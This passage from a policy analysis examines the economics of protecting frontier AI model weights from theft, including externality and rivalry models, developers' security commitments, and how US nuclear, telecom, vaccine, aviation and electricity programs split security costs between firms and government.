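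In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended the model to losses that fall on other people. The company still considers only its own loss when it chooses its security spending, z, but society would choose z by counting everyone's losses. Gordon and his colleagues found that the extra spending society would want is at most 37 percent of the expected loss to others, so even a very large externality doesn't justify unlimited spending.

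### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A theft of weights would cost a developer $10 billion and everyone else $40 billion. If the developer spends z billion dollars on security, the probability of theft is 0.5/(1 + z), so it is 50 percent with no spending and 25 percent with $1 billion.

The developer's expected cost, in billions, is z + 10 × 0.5/(1 + z), or z + 5/(1 + z). This is smallest when (1 + z)² = 5, which gives z = 1.24. The developer spends $1.24 billion and accepts a 22 percent risk of theft.

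The expected cost to society includes the whole $50 billion loss, so it is z + 25/(1 + z). This is smallest when (1 + z)² = 25, or z = 4, so it would be best for society if the developer spent $4 billion and cut the risk to 10 percent. The extra $2.76 billion of security would prevent about $6.2 billion of expected damage.

A government could get the developer to spend $4 billion on security by paying 80 percent of the bill through a matching grant. The developer would then pay 20 cents of each dollar, and its expected cost would be 0.2z + 5/(1 + z), which is also smallest at z = 4. The right rate is 80 percent because others bear 80 percent of the loss. A law requiring $4 billion of spending would give the same protection.

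| | Security spending | Risk of theft | Expected cost to the developer | Expected cost to everyone else, including taxpayers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | $1.24 billion | 22% | $3.47 billion | $8.94 billion | $12.42 billion |
| 80% matching grant | $4 billion | 10% | $1.80 billion | $7.20 billion | $9 billion |
| Mandate | $4 billion | 10% | $5 billion | $4 billion | $9 billion |

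The grant and the mandate reduce the total cost by the same amount but divide it differently. With the grant, taxpayers pay $3.2 billion and the developer ends up better off than if the government had done nothing. With the mandate, taxpayers pay nothing for the security and the developer's expected cost rises from $3.47 billion to $5 billion. Proof that developers underspend would therefore be a good argument for government intervention, but it wouldn't settle whether the government should subsidize security or require it.

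The grant also costs taxpayers more than the $2.76 billion it adds to security spending, because some of it replaces money the developer would have spent anyway.

### Where the model fits badly

Gordon and Loeb assume that a company can buy security in small increments. This is a reasonable approximation for hiring guards or analysts, but a half-finished isolated network may give much less than half the protection of a complete one.

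They also wrote that their model doesn't cover national assets or catastrophic losses. It assumes that a company cares only about its average loss, whereas most people would pay extra to avoid a small chance of ruin. If a stolen AI model could help someone cause a disaster, society would probably want to spend more than the formula suggests.

Gordon and Loeb also showed that a company may be right to spend little or nothing on information that is extremely hard to protect, which may help explain why developers do so little about state attackers. In one of their two families of functions, security spending raises v to a higher power. A budget large enough to square v would cut a 50 percent chance of a successful attack to 25 percent, but a 99 percent chance only to about 98 percent. A developer could sensibly spend its money on stopping criminals and not try to stop the best foreign intelligence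 services.

Society might still want to pay for that one percentage point. If an attack is certain to come, it is worth about $100 million to a developer that would lose $10 billion and about $500 million to a society that would lose $50 billion. If it costs $200 million, the developer will decline, even though it would be worth the price to society. If it costs $1 billion, it isn't worth buying for either of them. So the public's larger loss supports spending on SL5 only if the defenses work well enough, and RAND's experts disagreed most about whether they do.

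### Rivalry between developers

Security can also be too weak when a theft harms only the developers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of two competing developers can spend $1 billion on strong security and lower its own expected losses from theft by $2 billion. If both do this, each gains $1 billion. But strong security slows research, so if only one does it, it loses $3 billion in profit to its faster rival.

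| | B secures its model | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A secures its model | A gains $1 billion, B gains $1 billion | A loses $2 billion, B gains $3 billion |
| A does not | A gains $3 billion, B loses $2 billion | No change for either |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Each makes more money by skipping the security, whatever the other does, so both skip it, even though they would be better off if both bought it.

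A grant is a poor solution here. Even if the government paid the whole $1 billion for security, a developer would still do better without it, because most of the cost of security is lost business. The government would have to pay each developer more than $2 billion to make it adopt the security. A rule requiring both developers to adopt it would leave each of them $1 billion better off, and taxpayers would pay only for enforcement. If rivalry is the main reason for weak security, developers should want a mandate, as long as it covers all their serious competitors.

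The dilemma is easier to solve if the faster developer gains less. Suppose many customers wait for the delayed model, so the faster developer gains only $0.5 billion while the slower one still loses $2 billion. Each would then choose security if it were sure the other would too, but would skip it if it had doubts.

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) describes a problem of this kind among airlines. In its example, screening bags costs an airline $95 and a bomb would cost it $1,000. An airline that doesn't screen has a 10 percent chance of someone checking a bomb onto it, and a 20 percent chance of passing a bomb to the other airline's plane. If the other airline screens, screening saves an airline $100 on average, more than its cost. If the other airline doesn't, screening saves only $80, because a bomb could still arrive in a transferred bag. Each airline therefore gains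 from screening only if the other screens, so either both do or neither does.

A modest policy can solve this type of problem. A tax of just over $15 on airlines that don't screen, or a subsidy of the same size for those that do, makes screening worthwhile whatever the other airline does. An industry association could do the same by refusing to accept bags from airlines that break its rules. Public money would pay for confidence that everyone else will comply, which can cost much less than the security itself.

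AI Lab Watch, a publication that follows AI developers' safety practices, points out that a company can't easily prove its security level even if it wants to, so its competitors will reasonably suspect it of cutting corners. Independent audits might therefore improve security more than their price suggests. AI Lab Watch also notes that a developer might strengthen its security before its competitors do because this could make it the government's preferred supplier.

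### Why one secure lab is not enough

A foreign intelligence service may not care which American developer it steals from if several have equally good models. Suppose five developers each face a 20 percent chance of model weight theft, and that these risks are independent. The chance of theft from at least one of them is 67 percent. If one developer cuts its risk to 5 percent, that chance falls only to 61 percent. If all five do, it falls to 23 percent.

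A developer that improves its security alone gets most of the private benefit, because its own model is much safer, but the public gets little. Kunreuther and Heal found a similar problem in computer networks where a hacker who breaks into one machine can reach all the others. As the number of unprotected machines grows, the benefit of protecting one more falls toward zero. A break-in at one AI lab doesn't open the other labs' networks, but the harm to the public spreads in much the same way.

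Some security measures can make other developers less safe. Kunreuther and Heal note that a visible burglar alarm sends burglars to a neighbor's house. Similarly, obvious guards and checkpoints at one lab may send spies to a weaker lab, so companies might spend too much on visible defenses. Hidden protection makes others safer. Kunreuther and Heal cite research on LoJack, a concealed device for tracking stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have it, so it deters them from stealing any car, and its buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit to society. This is unusually good evidence of an externality in security, but it comes from car theft, and nobody has shown that hidden defenses at AI labs deter spies in the same way.

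### Which parts of security are public goods

A public good is something people can use without leaving less for others, and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Some of the work in Nevo's plan is close to a public good, but much of the rest protects only one developer's site.

| Type of security | Can several developers use it at once? | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Yes, though wide sharing may expose secret sources | Every developer that the same spies might attack |
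| Research on secure hardware | Yes, once engineers know how to build it | Developers, cloud companies and other users of the hardware |
| Technical standards | Yes | Everyone who builds, buys or inspects secure systems |
| Tools for checking software | Yes, because copying them costs almost nothing | Most companies that write software |
| Test attacks | No, because a team can test only one site at a time | Mainly the developer, plus others who learn from the results |
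| Guards, walls and isolated networks | No | Mainly the developer, plus those whom a theft would harm |

Suppose a $500 million research project on tamper-resistant chips would be worth $150 million to each of five developers. The project would be worth doing, because its total value to them would be $750 million, but no single developer would pay for it. They could share the cost, but each would prefer to let the others pay and then use the results. The government has a good reason to fund this project even if a theft would harm nobody outside the industry.

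A developer gets the benefit of every dollar it spends on guards at its own data center, so public money for them makes sense only if a theft would do a lot of harm to others, and the right amount depends on how much harm. The public-good argument is therefore strong for the research, standards and intelligence in Nevo's plan, but it does little to justify paying for the full-scale sites, which are the most expensive part.

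The market supplies some of these goods. A chip maker that invents a safer chip can patent it and recover the cost from its customers, and chip makers already sell confidential computing this way. They are less likely to pay for defenses that only a handful of frontier developers would buy, or for standards that everyone can read for free. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) is government-funded advice that any developer can use.

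### How much developers themselves could lose

The worked example assumed that a theft would cost the developer $10 billion. This may be far too low for a company like Anthropic, which raised about $81 billion in November by selling only part of its stock. If a theft would cost the developer $100 billion and others still $40 billion, the developer would spend $6.07 billion, leaving a 7.1 percent risk of theft. Society would want it to spend $7.37 billion, which would lower the risk to 6 percent. The developer would still underspend, but fixing this would make little difference. The right matching grant would fall from 80 percent to 29 percent.

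This is a serious objection to large subsidies, but its strength depends on who the thief is. A criminal who published the weights could destroy much of a model's commercial value, and a foreign company that sold a copy could take the developer's customers. But if a spy agency secretly used the model to plan cyberattacks, the developer might lose no customers and never learn of the theft. Large valuations give companies good reason to defend against theft by criminals and competitors, but much less reason to defend against secret use by a state. SL5 is meant to stop the most capable states, so the externality is probably largest at the level of protection that costs the most.

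Nobody appears to have measured the loss to others, and measuring it would be very hard. A government would have to put a price on things like a seven-month lead over China or a somewhat higher chance of an attack on a power grid. Its estimate could be much too high or much too low. If the loss to others in the worked example were $400 billion instead of $40 billion, society would want about $13 billion of security.

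If a theft would cost society only $10 billion, the best level of security spending for society would be $2.16 billion. An 80 percent grant would still lead the developer to spend $4 billion, and the total expected cost to society would be $6 billion, compared with $5.7 billion without the grant. A subsidy that is too large can therefore be worse than none, even when the developer would otherwise spend too little.

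### Distillation as a substitute for theft

A rival that can't steal a model's weights can still copy some of the model's abilities by distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of doing this on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies collected billions of tokens from American models and got around the developers' regional restrictions through intermediaries called transfer stations. They also say the companies' teams shared premium subscriptions to save money.

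The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They write that it significantly shortens development and cuts training costs, and that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. Moonshot reportedly trained Kimi-K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5, which was released only in June.

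If rivals can get much of a model's ability this way, a theft adds less harm and preventing it is worth less. Suppose distillation halves the extra damage that a theft would do in the worked example, to $5 billion for the developer and $20 billion for others. The developer would then spend $0.58 billion, while the best amount for society would be $2.54 billion. Both amounts are much lower than before, but the developer still underspends because others bear 80 percent of the loss.

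Distillation is also an imperfect substitute for theft. Outsiders can distill only a model that answers their questions, so a spy agency that wants an unreleased model with dangerous hacking skills still has to steal it. Outsiders also have to pay to train their own model, which may not learn everything the original can do.

The most useful defenses against distillation differ from those against theft. The agencies recommend that developers look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share information with cloud companies. Sharing matters because distillers spread their requests over many providers, so no single company sees the whole campaign. A government with a limited budget should compare this inexpensive work with another layer of physical protection for the weights. But if developers manage to stop distillation, theft will become more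 attractive, and protecting the weights will be worth more.

### What developers have promised

To show directly that developers underspend, we would need to compare what they spend on protecting weights with the damage a theft would do. Neither figure seems to be public. Some indirect evidence comes from the older industries that Mitch and colleagues studied, where the bodies that set up security rules believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. This shows how common the belief is, but not whether it is true of AI developers.

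Developers' promises are more informative. In the 2025 policies that AI Lab Watch compared, OpenAI described its security standard so vaguely that outsiders would have trouble telling whether the company met it. AI Lab Watch thought it sounded like SL2 or slightly better. Google DeepMind recommended only about SL2 for some dangerous abilities. According to Nevo, these include substantially increasing someone's ability to cause mass casualties.

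Anthropic's standard made exceptions for targeted state programs and for employees who could request access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic added the exception for employees shortly before the standard took effect, and AI Lab Watch suspects the company couldn't meet the earlier version. The employee exception also matters for outside attackers, because many of them could hack an employee's account.

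All three developers also reserved the right to do less if their competitors did less. OpenAI said it could lower its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones, though it would stay more protective than that developer. DeepMind said its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic had a similar clause. These statements fit the theory that rivalry weakens security, but a company that wanted to save money for other reasons could use the same excuse.

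Before Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it had unilaterally promised to protect its most advanced future models against theft by states, Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company now recommends this level of security, roughly SL4, for the whole industry. It also dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The change was smaller than it looks, because the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones, and the company kept all its existing protections.

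The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. It recommends roughly SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic itself plans to maintain or improve its current protections and pay for ambitious research on stopping the best-resourced attackers. It writes of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It thinks that if one developer paused for safety while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

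This is probably the best evidence that developers will underspend, because a leading developer has described both the security it thinks the world needs and the lower level it will promise on its own. But Anthropic may spend more on security than its promise requires. Money also may not be the only obstacle. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, said security as strong as SL5 isn't currently possible. If so, a grant for research would accomplish more than one for guards and buildings.

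Anthropic wants outside bodies to decide which developers must make a case for their safety and whether that case is good enough. The rivalry argument predicts that a developer would want this, and Anthropic is asking for common rules, not public money. Williams and Freund think the company should push harder for such rules if it believes its own reasoning.

Rivalry can also improve security. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if they are more effective and the cost is comparable. It has also paid for some of the research that Nevo wants the government to fund. In an October update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype of its main workflows and infrastructure under extreme security practices. A prototype is much cheaper than running the whole company that way, but this kind of early work would make a later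 move to SL5 faster.

In late November, Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Its chief executive said the delay could last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes this as a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. A developer that accepts such a delay has some room to resist competition. However, the safeguards CyberScoop describes are meant to prevent unauthorized hacking, and there is no indication that the delay was meant to protect the weights from theft. A developer can also usually keep using a model internally while it postpones the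 release, so a delay sets it back less than SL5, which would slow the research itself.

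## How governments have shared the cost of protecting private firms from hostile states

The United States has split the cost of security between taxpayers and private firms in at least five other industries: nuclear power, telecommunications, vaccines, aviation and electricity. In each case, officials had to decide how much protection companies owed the public and who would pay for the rest. The attackers weren't always foreign states, and none of these industries guards anything quite like model weights.

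### Nuclear plants and enemies of the state

In the 1960s, some people feared that Cuba would attack nuclear power plants in Florida. The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated the plants, decided in 1967 that their owners didn't have to prepare for this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later took over as regulator and kept the rule. Under the NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, a company applying for a reactor license doesn't need design features or other measures specifically to withstand such attacks, including sabotage.

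Paul Siegel challenged the rule and lost in the D.C. Circuit in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968). The commission had argued that designing a reactor to survive every modern weapon was impractical, and that the country's armed forces and security services provided the basic protection against enemy attack, a risk it called "shared by the nation as a whole."

The enemy-of-the-state rule relieves nuclear plant owners of the duty to defend against attacks by enemies of the United States, on the understanding that taxpayers already fund an army and an air force. It gives owners no money, and they must still stop smaller attacks. Since 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has defined these in a "design basis threat," a description of the attackers that a plant's own guards must be able to defeat, which it has expanded several times.

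| Year | What the plant's guards had to prepare for |
|---|---|
| 1977 | Saboteurs with hand-held weapons and possibly inside information |
| 1994 | Attackers in four-wheel-drive vehicles, including vehicle bombs |
| 2003 | A larger threat, described in orders that the public can't read |
| 2007 | Several groups using different entrances, attackers willing to die, boat bombs and cyberattacks |

The 1994 change followed an intrusion at a nuclear plant and the 1993 truck bombing of the World Trade Center. The industry objected that the enemy-of-the-state rule exempted it from installing vehicle barriers. The NRC disagreed because it is practical for a company to build a barrier but not a missile defense.

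After September 11, 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered nuclear plants to add guards, patrols and barriers, check vehicles farther from the reactor and screen workers more thoroughly. A 2003 order described the largest reasonable threat that a regulated private security force should have to defend against under existing law, and gave the industry 18 months to comply, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In 2005, Congress told the NRC to revise its description of the threat again and consider 12 factors, including suicide attacks and attacks from the air. In response, the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) turned much of the 2003 order into a public regulation. The number of assumed attackers and their exact weapons remain secret, and the NRC can update these details without changing the regulation.

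The design basis threat depends on what attackers can do, not on who sent them. If the secret details describe six people with rifles, the guards have to be ready for six foreign soldiers as well as six terrorists. Some commenters on the 2007 rule wanted a clear boundary between the owner's responsibility and the government's. The NRC replied that a fixed boundary was neither possible nor desirable, and that the owner and the government should both respond with whatever they have.

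Public Citizen, a consumer group, had already sued over the 2003 changes because the NRC made them without the usual public process. That case ended when the NRC agreed to hold one. Public Citizen considered the resulting rule inadequate because plants still didn't have to defend against an attack like September 11, so it sued again with the state of New York and a California group, Mothers for Peace. They lost in 2009. Hall (2009) wrote for the majority in *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the NRC could limit guards' duties to threats they could reasonably be expected to fight. Private guards can't have anti-aircraft weapons, and the NRC could rely on other federal agencies to keep hijacked planes away. One judge partly dissented, citing several studies, some commissioned by the NRC, that found some plants might not withstand a crash.

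Plant owners pay for all of this and try to recover the money from electricity customers. The NRC can't legally consider cost when it decides how much protection is adequate, but it can when it requires more than that, as it did with the vehicle barriers. After 2001, lawmakers proposed replacing the private guards with federal ones. The NRC opposed this, partly because it would have needed more than 7,000 new workers, over twice its existing staff, and perhaps more than $1 billion a year. It also worried that in an emergency one group of employees would answer to the owner and another to the government. A 1976 study for Congress had found that federal guards would be no more effective than well-trained private ones.

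A 2005 law requires the NRC to test the guards at each plant with mock attacks at least once every three years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*. NRC staff design and judge the exercises. In 2007 the company that managed the mock attackers also guarded many of the plants, but no attacker could take part at their home site. The NRC publishes overall results but keeps the details of individual plants secret. The exercises measure whether guards can beat the threat in the rule, which is more than most security programs measure, but they can't show how many real attackers the guards deterred.

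Applied to AI, this division would make developers responsible for defenses up to perhaps SL4 and the state responsible for defending against the top-priority operations that SL5 is meant to stop. The state can protect reactors because it has fighter jets and controls the airspace, but it has nothing similar between a foreign hacker and a developer's servers. A foreign army would also have to start a war to attack an American reactor, while foreign intelligence services try to steal secrets every day. Exempting developers from defending against top-priority operations without adding new public protection would therefore leave weights undefended against the most capable attackers. But the nuclear case still supports asking developers to first meet a demanding standard at their own expense, including against attackers who work for a state.

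### Removing Chinese equipment from phone networks

Many small American phone and internet companies bought equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. American officials feared that the Chinese government could use it to spy on or disrupt communications. Techdirt's *Surprise* (2022) points out that accusations that Huawei's equipment was used for spying had never been proven. The government was acting mostly on what a hostile state might do, as is the case with protecting AI weights.

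In 2020 Congress created a program, run by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), to reimburse carriers for replacing the equipment. A carrier estimates its costs from an official price list or its own documents, and the FCC approves an amount. The carrier submits invoices as it does the work. Reviewers compare the old and new equipment, which makes it harder for the carrier to buy an expensive upgrade with public money. Finally, the carrier certifies that it has removed and disposed of all the old equipment. If it breaks the rules and doesn't correct the problem, it has to return all the money.

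Congress initially provided $1.9 billion, of which $1.895 billion was for reimbursements, according to the Congressional Research Service. By February 2022, the estimated cost had risen from $1.8 billion to $5.6 billion. The FCC eventually approved $4.98 billion, according to its report to Congress, *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). That left a shortfall of $3.08 billion.

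At first, carriers received about 39.5 percent of their approved costs. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury, and in 2025 carriers with two million or fewer customers got their full allocations. Level 3, a larger company that had received nothing until then, got about 30 percent of its approved costs from what was left. The FCC (2026) repaid the Treasury in September, helped by an auction of radio frequencies that drew $3.572 billion in winning bids. Taxpayers still bore the cost, since money from such auctions normally goes to the Treasury.

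Most carriers had until May 8, 2026 to finish the work. By mid-June, smaller carriers had certified that it was complete for 53 of their 126 applications, or 42 percent, and the paperwork was also finished for only 12. The FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims by the end of May, about 30 percent of the approved costs. It granted 26 extensions of up to six months that spring and said it didn't plan to grant more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions*. In September, it conditionally granted four more in its *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (2026).

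Some of the delay had little to do with money. In their latest updates, about 35 percent of carriers reported trouble getting replacement equipment, and smaller shares mentioned bad weather, permits or a lack of workers. But the funding gap probably hurt security too. A carrier that can afford to replace only four of its ten towers still has Huawei equipment in its network, so partial funding may improve security very little for years.

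The FCC measures how well it runs the program. It starts reviewing a claim in less than two days on average and considers fewer than one in a thousand payments improper. But it doesn't estimate how much harder spying or sabotage has become. The number of finished projects is a rough substitute, and it relies partly on what carriers report. A Utah broadband provider paid $11,000 to settle an FCC investigation and admitted it couldn't confirm that it had properly destroyed its foreign equipment, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. The FCC has also proposed fining another company $14,000 for keeping inspectors out of two of its premises.

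Of the five cases, this is the closest to a government grant for lab security, but the resemblance is limited. Congress mainly wanted to help small carriers, many of them rural, that would have struggled to pay, whereas frontier developers can raise tens of billions of dollars. Removing a listed company's equipment is also a clear task that an inspector can check by looking in a cabinet, while securing a lab against China's best hackers is harder to define and to check.

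The cost overrun is more relevant, because approved costs came to 2.6 times the original appropriation even though the job used ordinary commercial equipment. If SL5 facilities estimated at $30 billion (an invented figure, as before) overran by the same factor, they would cost about $79 billion. Their cost is probably even harder to predict, since SL5 needs equipment that engineers are still developing. Delays would matter more as well, because a Huawei antenna is about as dangerous after six years as it was at the start, while a frontier model may be out of date long before then.

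### Protecting the vaccine makers

Operation Warp Speed was the American government's 2020 program to produce 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine by January 2021. The Defense Department's page on *Operation Warp Speed* lists security as one of its five areas of work. Soon after the pandemic began, a team from the Pentagon, the NSA, the FBI and the departments of Homeland Security and Health started helping the companies involved, including Moderna, Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca.

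The threat came largely from states. According to CyberScoop's *How the government is keeping hackers from disrupting coronavirus vaccine research*, the NSA detected Russian intelligence hackers going after American vaccine research, and hackers linked to Chinese intelligence targeted Moderna. Officials worried about theft, but they worried at least as much that someone would alter or delete trial data, which could have wasted months of research or led the government to approve a harmful vaccine.

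Federal agencies gave the companies several services:

- classified and unclassified briefings on threats
- scans of their internet-connected devices for weaknesses
- technical clues from attacks on other companies in the program
- help after an incident, with CISA staff assigned to some of the most prominent companies

The NSA also assessed companies' security, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NSA aided cyber security and trusted computing in Operation Warp Speed* (2021). Other staff worked inside the manufacturing process to protect raw material deliveries and screened the people involved before each shipment, according to DVIDS's *Operation Warp Speed security team guards virus-fighting effort*. The US Marshals Service helped secure the vaccines on their way to clinics, Air Force Medicine reports.

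Companies kept responsibility for their own networks. Moderna, for example, had an internal security team and outside contractors as well as help from the FBI. Taxpayers paid for the federal staff, but the government doesn't appear to have published a separate figure for the cost of the security work.

It isn't clear how much the help achieved. The first vaccines reached the public in December 2020, and there was no known case of hackers corrupting American trial data. But nobody can say what would have happened without the federal team, and no public evaluation seems to have examined this. That December, hackers also bypassed the companies by breaking into the European Medicines Agency and taking documents that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted for approval. An AI developer that gives its weights or security plans to partners or regulators faces the same risk.

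Keith Alexander, a former director of the NSA, argued that a company facing a nation-state on its own will lose every time. Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert, was less worried about theft because scientists would soon publish the trial results anyway. His argument doesn't apply to model weights that the developer never intends to release.

Warp Speed is good evidence that agencies can quickly set up intelligence sharing and technical help for private companies, even in an industry they know little about. The NSA had no history of working on health, and its cybersecurity directorate was less than a year old. But the companies had unusual reasons to cooperate, because the government was paying for much of the vaccine effort and, like them, wanted a vaccine as soon as possible. An AI developer may be less sure that the government shares its goals, especially after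 the events of 2026. Developers would also need help for as long as they made models worth stealing, whereas the vaccine emergency was temporary.

### Airport screening after 2001

Before September 11, 2001, U.S. airlines were responsible for screening passengers. They hired contractors, who usually paid screeners low wages, and annual staff turnover exceeded 100 percent at many large airports. In November 2001, Congress created what became the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it a year to put federal screeners in airports. A few airports, including San Francisco's, have kept private screeners under federal supervision.

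Congress charged passengers $2.50 for each flight, up to $5 for a one-way trip. It also made airlines pay a fee based on what they had spent on screening in 2000, so they didn't immediately keep as profit what they saved when the government took over screening. In 2014 it ended the airlines' fee and raised the passengers' fee to $5.60 for a one-way trip. The fees have never covered the whole cost of aviation security, and taxpayers pay the rest.

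Congress made airport screening a federal job while the NRC was opposing federal guards at nuclear plants. The quality of the private workforce explains part of the difference. The NRC described its industry's guards as well trained and likely to stay in their jobs, and airport screeners in 2001 were neither. Poor screening by one airline also endangered people on the ground and other airlines' passengers, much as in Kunreuther and Heal's example of transferred bags. By this standard, the case for a government takeover of lab security would depend on how badly developers do the job themselves. Some developers' security was well behind others' in 2025, but there is much less public evidence of their failures than there was of the airlines'.

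In 2015, leaked TSA test results showed that undercover investigators had got banned items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, which doesn't suggest that federal screeners automatically do better than private ones. The tests couldn't measure how many real attackers the checkpoints deterred. No hijacking like those of 2001 has happened in the United States since, but airlines also fitted reinforced cockpit doors and passengers became much more likely to fight back, so it is hard to tell how much the screeners contributed.

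The passenger fee may be more useful to AI policy than the takeover. The $5.60 fee is 2 percent of a $280 one-way ticket. If American AI developers sold $100 billion of services a year (another invented figure), a 2 percent charge would raise $2 billion a year for shared security work such as research and test attacks. Every developer would pay, so none would fall behind its American rivals by contributing. But foreign developers would avoid the charge on sales abroad, and so would anyone who ran a free model on their own computers.

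Aviation is otherwise a weak precedent for defense against states. Screeners mostly look for weapons that terrorists or disturbed passengers might carry, and they repeat the same checks millions of times a day. Securing a lab takes a smaller number of specialists, who do much of their work on equipment that only the developer fully understands.

### Letting electricity customers pay

In December 2015, hackers that Western governments linked to Russia cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. American officials have since warned that Chinese state hackers have broken into the networks of companies that run critical infrastructure, possibly to prepare for wartime sabotage.

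The 2005 law that required the NRC to revise its design basis threat also made reliability standards mandatory for the grid. An industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them and can fine companies that don't comply. FERC approved the first mandatory cybersecurity standards in 2008. They apply to the high-voltage system and large power plants but mostly leave out the local lines that reach people's homes.

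Utilities usually have a local monopoly, and regulators set many of their prices, so the government has a simple way to fund security without using taxes. Congress told FERC to let transmission companies recover all prudent costs of meeting the mandatory standards through the rates they charge. State regulators make similar decisions about local service. Customers therefore pay for security through their utility bills, much as they pay for poles and other equipment.

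A utility normally earns a profit on equipment it buys but only gets its money back on ordinary expenses, such as software subscriptions or analysts' salaries. This may encourage it to buy a new machine when it would be better to hire someone to watch the network. In a 2021 infrastructure law, Congress asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to reward utilities for going beyond the required cybersecurity standards. Under a 2023 FERC rule, a utility can treat some voluntary cybersecurity expenses as investments and earn a return on them for up to five years. These expenses can include the cost of joining the Energy Department's program for sharing threat information.

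Suppose a utility spends $10 million on extra network monitoring, recovers $2 million a year from customers for five years and earns 10 percent a year on the amount still outstanding. The return is $1 million in the first year, $800,000 in the second and so on, for a total of $3 million. Customers pay $13 million in all, and the $3 million return gives the utility a reason to make the investment voluntarily. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission considered letting utilities earn a higher rate of return on these investments as well, but decided against it.

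Auditors check whether utilities comply with the mandatory standards, and large violations have led to multimillion-dollar fines. There doesn't seem to be a public evaluation of how many intrusions the standards have prevented, or of whether the newer incentives led utilities to buy protection they wouldn't have bought anyway.

AI developers have no regulated rates, so no regulator can promise that customers will cover their costs. A developer that raised its prices to pay for SL5 could lose customers to one that didn't. If a law required the same security from every major developer, they could all raise prices together, which would put them in nearly the same position as utilities. But many AI customers can switch to a Chinese model, an option that electricity customers don't have. Passing the cost on to customers should therefore work best for security that adds only a little to the price.

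### Where the line fell and what anyone measured

| Industry | Who mainly pays | What the company has to do | What the state does | Public evidence on security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Owners and their customers | Defeat the design basis threat | Defend against larger attacks, test the guards | Results of mock attacks, mostly in summary |
| Telecommunications | Taxpayers | Replace the equipment | Reimburse approved costs | Number of finished projects |
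| Vaccines | Taxpayers for federal help, companies for their own teams | Run its own security | Share intelligence, scan for weaknesses, protect deliveries | No evaluation found |
| Aviation | Passengers and taxpayers | Help secure its planes and operations | Screen passengers and bags | Undercover tests, with poor results in 2015 |
| Electricity | Customers | Meet mandatory standards | Approve and enforce standards, share intelligence | Compliance audits |

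The government didn't excuse companies in any of these industries from basic security just because the attacker might be a foreign state. It usually took over only what a company couldn't practically or lawfully do, such as shooting down a plane or collecting foreign intelligence. The main exception is airport screening, which private companies could do but had done badly.

Who paid depended a good deal on the companies' customers. Customers paid where they had few alternatives, as in electricity. Taxpayers reimbursed companies directly in telecommunications, where many carriers were small and the government wanted them to discard equipment that still worked. None of the five cases is a precedent for giving large, well-funded companies cash to meet a standard they could afford to meet themselves. The cases offer more support for free intelligence and technical help, or for a charge that every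 company in an industry must pay.

The evidence on results is weak for all five programs. Nuclear power and aviation at least have tests in which someone plays the attacker, and the aviation tests found serious failures that a count of screeners would have missed. But to measure what a program added, officials would also need to know how well the same sites would have done without it, and no such comparison seems to be public for any of the programs as a whole. Mitch and colleagues found that security regimes leave more gaps when they lack capable leadership, clear requirements, good checks or real penalties. That finding is useful for getting companies to adopt security measures, but governments can't use it to estimate how much safety their money will buy.

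A program for AI labs could produce better evidence at little extra cost. A government red team could attack each developer's systems before the developer received public money and again a year later, using the same methods and a similar amount of time. If the team reached the model weights in both tests, officials would have good reason to stop paying for that approach.

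## Defense and intelligence contracts as an indirect source of security money

A government that buys AI from a developer can pay for some of the developer's security without creating a subsidy program. It can repay security expenses under the contract, or it can require a certain level of protection and accept a higher price. Companies that build weapons and satellites for the Pentagon have recovered security costs in these ways for decades. The amount that contracts can contribute to AI labs' security depends mostly on how large a customer the government is.

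### How a contract repays security spending

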